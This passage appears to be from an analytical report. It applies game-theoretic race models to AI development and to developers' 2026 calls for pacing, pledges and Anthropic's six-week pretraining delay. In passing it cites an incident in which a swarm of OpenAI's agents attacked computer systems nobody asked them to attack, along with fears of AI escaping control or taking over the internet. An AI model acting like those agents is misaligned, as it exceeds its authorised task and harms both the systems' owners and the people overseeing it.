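| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.2 | 0 | 44% | 19% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.2 | 0 | 54% | 39% |

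Armstrong and colleagues highlight the surprising result that information makes the race more dangerous, but the middle column is more troubling for the argument about selfish actors. As e shrinks towards zero, the risk with two teams falls only to one in three. The teams' scores bunch together, so a team that took a little more care would lose to almost anyone, including a weaker and more reckless rival. Each team would be happy for a careful rival to win, but it cuts corners to keep a careless one from winning. If e is exactly zero, complete precautions by everyone are also an equilibrium, so distrust of the others' care keeps this race going.

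More teams usually mean more danger, but there is an exception in the private case. When μ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### Merging, bargaining and disagreement

Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims, but the teams in their model can't do any of these things. We can work out what would happen if they could.

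With e = 0.5 and none of the five teams knowing any team's capability, each expects a payoff of 0.24. If two of them merge and count a joint success as their own, four teams remain, the risk falls from 60% to 50%, and everyone expects 0.31, including the three teams that stayed out. A merger is itself a public good, but each team would rather that two others merged, because the partners must give up sole control.

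Bargaining has more to offer. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) expect a payoff of 0.25 each in equilibrium and would get 0.5 each if both took complete precautions (a safety of 1). Suppose they agree to do so. A team that then dropped its safety to 0.5 would win seven times out of eight, but only half of its wins would be safe, so it would expect 0.44, less than if it had kept the agreement. If it cut its safety only to 0.82, it would expect 0.54. Its rival's best reply would then be about 0.70, and the two would keep undercutting each other until both reached 0.5. The agreement fails through small breaches that each look reasonable, and those are the hardest for an inspector to find.

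The model also assumes that everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose two teams have an enmity of e = 0.5, just low enough for both to take full precautions, but one believes shortcuts are half as dangerous as they really are. In the new equilibrium, that team cuts its safety to 0.59. The other team, which knows the true danger, cuts its own to 0.73 to stay competitive, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 36%. In general, a team that thinks the danger is half as great must have half the enmity to be as careful. A developer can therefore value the shared outcome as highly as anyone and still start the race because it underestimates the danger.

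### Later models

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to states. It argues that racing to build superintelligence is irrational because the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Others use the same premise to argue that the United States must build it before China. But a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. An AI able to overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. And the few people in charge of such an AI could overthrow their own government.

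They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 (if we read their table with the column player's payoff first, as their description requires). By the rule for stag hunts, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above 11%.

Most of the argument rests on T being low. Some of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe would threaten a state that raced alone, since it could still lose control of its AI or suffer a coup. But much of the danger comes from rushing, and a state whose rival has stopped doesn't need to rush. They make a strong case that mutual restraint is better than a mutual race, but a weaker one that it is better than an unhurried attempt to win once the rival has stopped.

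One of their examples shows how much the decision depends on enmity. The United States thinks its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than a disaster (e = 1). It should therefore go ahead, since a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. If the Chinese project also had a 10% chance of escaping control, restraint would be the better choice once e fell below 0.44. Restraint would be better even at e = 1 if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to less than 10%. Both results assume that a government wants only to be safe. A government that also expected to profit from superintelligence would need a stronger reason to hold back.

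The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller model of two states. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the earlier model, any e below 1 already means that catastrophe is worse than defeat, although the preprint presents this possibility as an advance on that model. We can convert the preprint's results into the earlier model's units.

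Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and the outcome depends closely on capability and speed. If e is below 0.10, each state should pause whatever the other does. If e is between 0.10 and 0.39, they are in a stag hunt, and each should pause only if the other does. If the outcome depends more on luck, these limits rise to 0.32 and 0.57, because taking a shortcut adds less to a state's chance of winning.

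A state that is behind needs a stronger reason to pause than the leader does. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning an equal contest, it should pause when e is below 0.43, even if its rival races. But the other state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it should do so unless e is below 0.22. When e is between 0.22 and 0.43, only the leader should pause.

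Two features of this model make a pause look easier than it would be. First, a state can only pause completely or race with a 15% risk. If it could also take slightly more risk than a pausing rival, the highest enmity at which mutual full safety is stable would fall from 0.39 to 0.20. Second, a "pause" in the model still ends with somebody building superintelligence safely and winning. Under a real moratorium nobody wins, so a state that expected to finish first would also have to give up its expected win.

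Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see catastrophe as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. These show growing worry, but not whether leaders consider a catastrophe worse than before or only more likely, and few of them show how leaders compare it with defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives one reason the comparison is hard to make in practice, warning that a race could turn a crisis over Taiwan into war.

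### Reading the statements of 2026

In 2026 several leading developers said publicly that the industry should slow down. Those statements fit nearly every game in this report. A company that calls for a general slowdown reveals only that it prefers everyone slowing down (R) to everyone racing (P). If it offers to slow down provided that others do, it is claiming that it also prefers R to racing ahead while others slow down (T). If it slows down alone, to its own disadvantage, we learn something about whether it thinks its own conduct matters.

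The first large statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, its 1,134 initial signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes their premise that the world lacks such tools. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so signing did not commit any company to act. The statement does suggest that many people who know the technology well take the danger seriously and doubt that any company can deal with it alone.

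Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. That is also true in a stag hunt, but which game the labs are in affects what the signatories should ask for. Tools that let companies verify each other's restraint could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody would also have to punish companies that raced.

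One market-leading developer has in effect described its situation as a stag hunt. Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer is informative, but the company gives up nothing until rivals accept it. Rivals may also have trouble accepting it, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Lawfare's contributor argues that uncertainty about competition law already discourages cooperation on safety.

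### The pledges of September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

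His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and he also promised to let in outside evaluators.

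Neither man promised to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. If everybody slows down equally, nobody gives up any private prize, so a company could support the plan even if it valued the shared outcome only modestly. The plan does show a belief that whether a developer can slow down without losing out depends on what the others do.

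Evaluators would see the developers' trade secrets, but they could also help deal with the small breaches that destroy an agreement in the race model. Letting them in was the first and least demanding step, yet by December the blogger thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers had only partly kept their pledge. They had let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, had not given them the full access of an employee.

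Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help somewhat against misuse, but much less against loss of control if developers kept using their unreleased models to build the next ones.

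### Refusals

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay suggests that Meta is willing to give up some time for safety. His answer makes sense if each company can manage the danger in its own products and won't take more risks because its rivals are rushing. However, a developer trying to catch up would have a reason to give the same answer whatever it believed about the danger.

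President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, the developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. His refusal shows that he puts a high value on staying ahead, expects China not to stop, or thinks the danger is small, but it doesn't show which. His government has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A government with an enmity of 1 would not care whether a Chinese AI was safe, so these steps are weak evidence that even this administration's enmity is below 1.

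In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He would apparently mind China winning much more than an American rival winning.

One feared competitor can be enough to make otherwise friendly developers cut corners. Suppose that five American developers each have an enmity of 0.1 towards the others. With μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the limit for five teams is 0.2, so they all take full precautions. Now add an equally capable Chinese developer towards which each has an enmity of 1. An American developer's average enmity towards its five rivals rises to 0.28, while the limit for six teams is 0.17. It would now gain by cutting corners even if all the others took full precautions. This example exaggerates the effect if the Chinese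 developer is well behind, but it shows why somebody who trusts American rivals might still refuse to stop.

### A delay of six weeks

The November essay goes further than the September one because it reports a step Anthropic took alone. The company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using the time to strengthen security, had moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was poor.

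Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week sacrifice very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

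We can put invented but reasonable numbers into the test. Suppose Anthropic is one of five equally placed developers and the delay lowers its chance of being first from 20% to 18%. The delay is then worth it if it lowers the risk from Anthropic's own AI by about 2 percentage points at e = 0.2, or by about 10 points at e = 1.

If Anthropic published what it learned and every developer became equally safer, about half a point would be enough at e = 0.2. At e = 1, publication would make no difference, since a developer with that much enmity gets nothing from a rival's safe success. Amodei's stated strategy depends heavily on making other developers safer. He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in adopting it. If he is right, Anthropic's marginal effect is larger than its own chance of winning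 would suggest. But he is describing his own company's influence, and thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

The delay is the year's best evidence that a developer thought its own restraint worthwhile, though it is modest evidence. Smaller-scale research continued and made up some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One of them bars a new frontier model from doing research on its successors for 14 days, whereas he wants a law to require 60 to 90.

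The delay may not have cost Anthropic's owners much either. The company had gone public on 19 November, and UA.News reports that its shares rose 16% on the day the essay appeared. A broker also recommended the shares and an important index added them that day, so the rise doesn't prove investors liked the delay. Better security may also justify a six-week delay for purely commercial reasons.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

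Other developers' statements went further than their actions. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that the industry should limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raise the limit only as safeguards improve. They said OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than build it and lose human control. UA.News points out that they did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate the proposed measure of intelligence in different ways, which would make a limit hard to verify.

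On the same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four frontier models since the middle of October. These releases broke no promise, because the proposed pact did not limit the pace of development. But anyone who took Google's support as a sign that it would slow down would have been wrong.

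Critics suspect that the private prize for cooperating is larger than it looks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down would suit the developers because each new model costs far more than the last. If either is right, w could be negative for a slowdown that bound everyone, and a selfish developer would ask for one even if it thought the danger was trivial. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture, since companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while people are arguing about AI regulation loudly and in public. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but he has an obvious w of his own, because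 fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

A law would only partly help us tell these explanations apart, but it would remove the main reason careful developers give for not being more careful. Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough because one company that ignores them could endanger everyone. That makes safety a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least careful company. According to Ya Libnan's reprint, there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay.

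The blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party, including China. If he would, he objects to stopping because of what rivals would do, and verification could address that. If he wouldn't, as thezvi suspects, Anthropic would keep building even if it were certain that the others would stop, either because Amodei thinks the danger is manageable or because he doesn't want to wait for the benefits.
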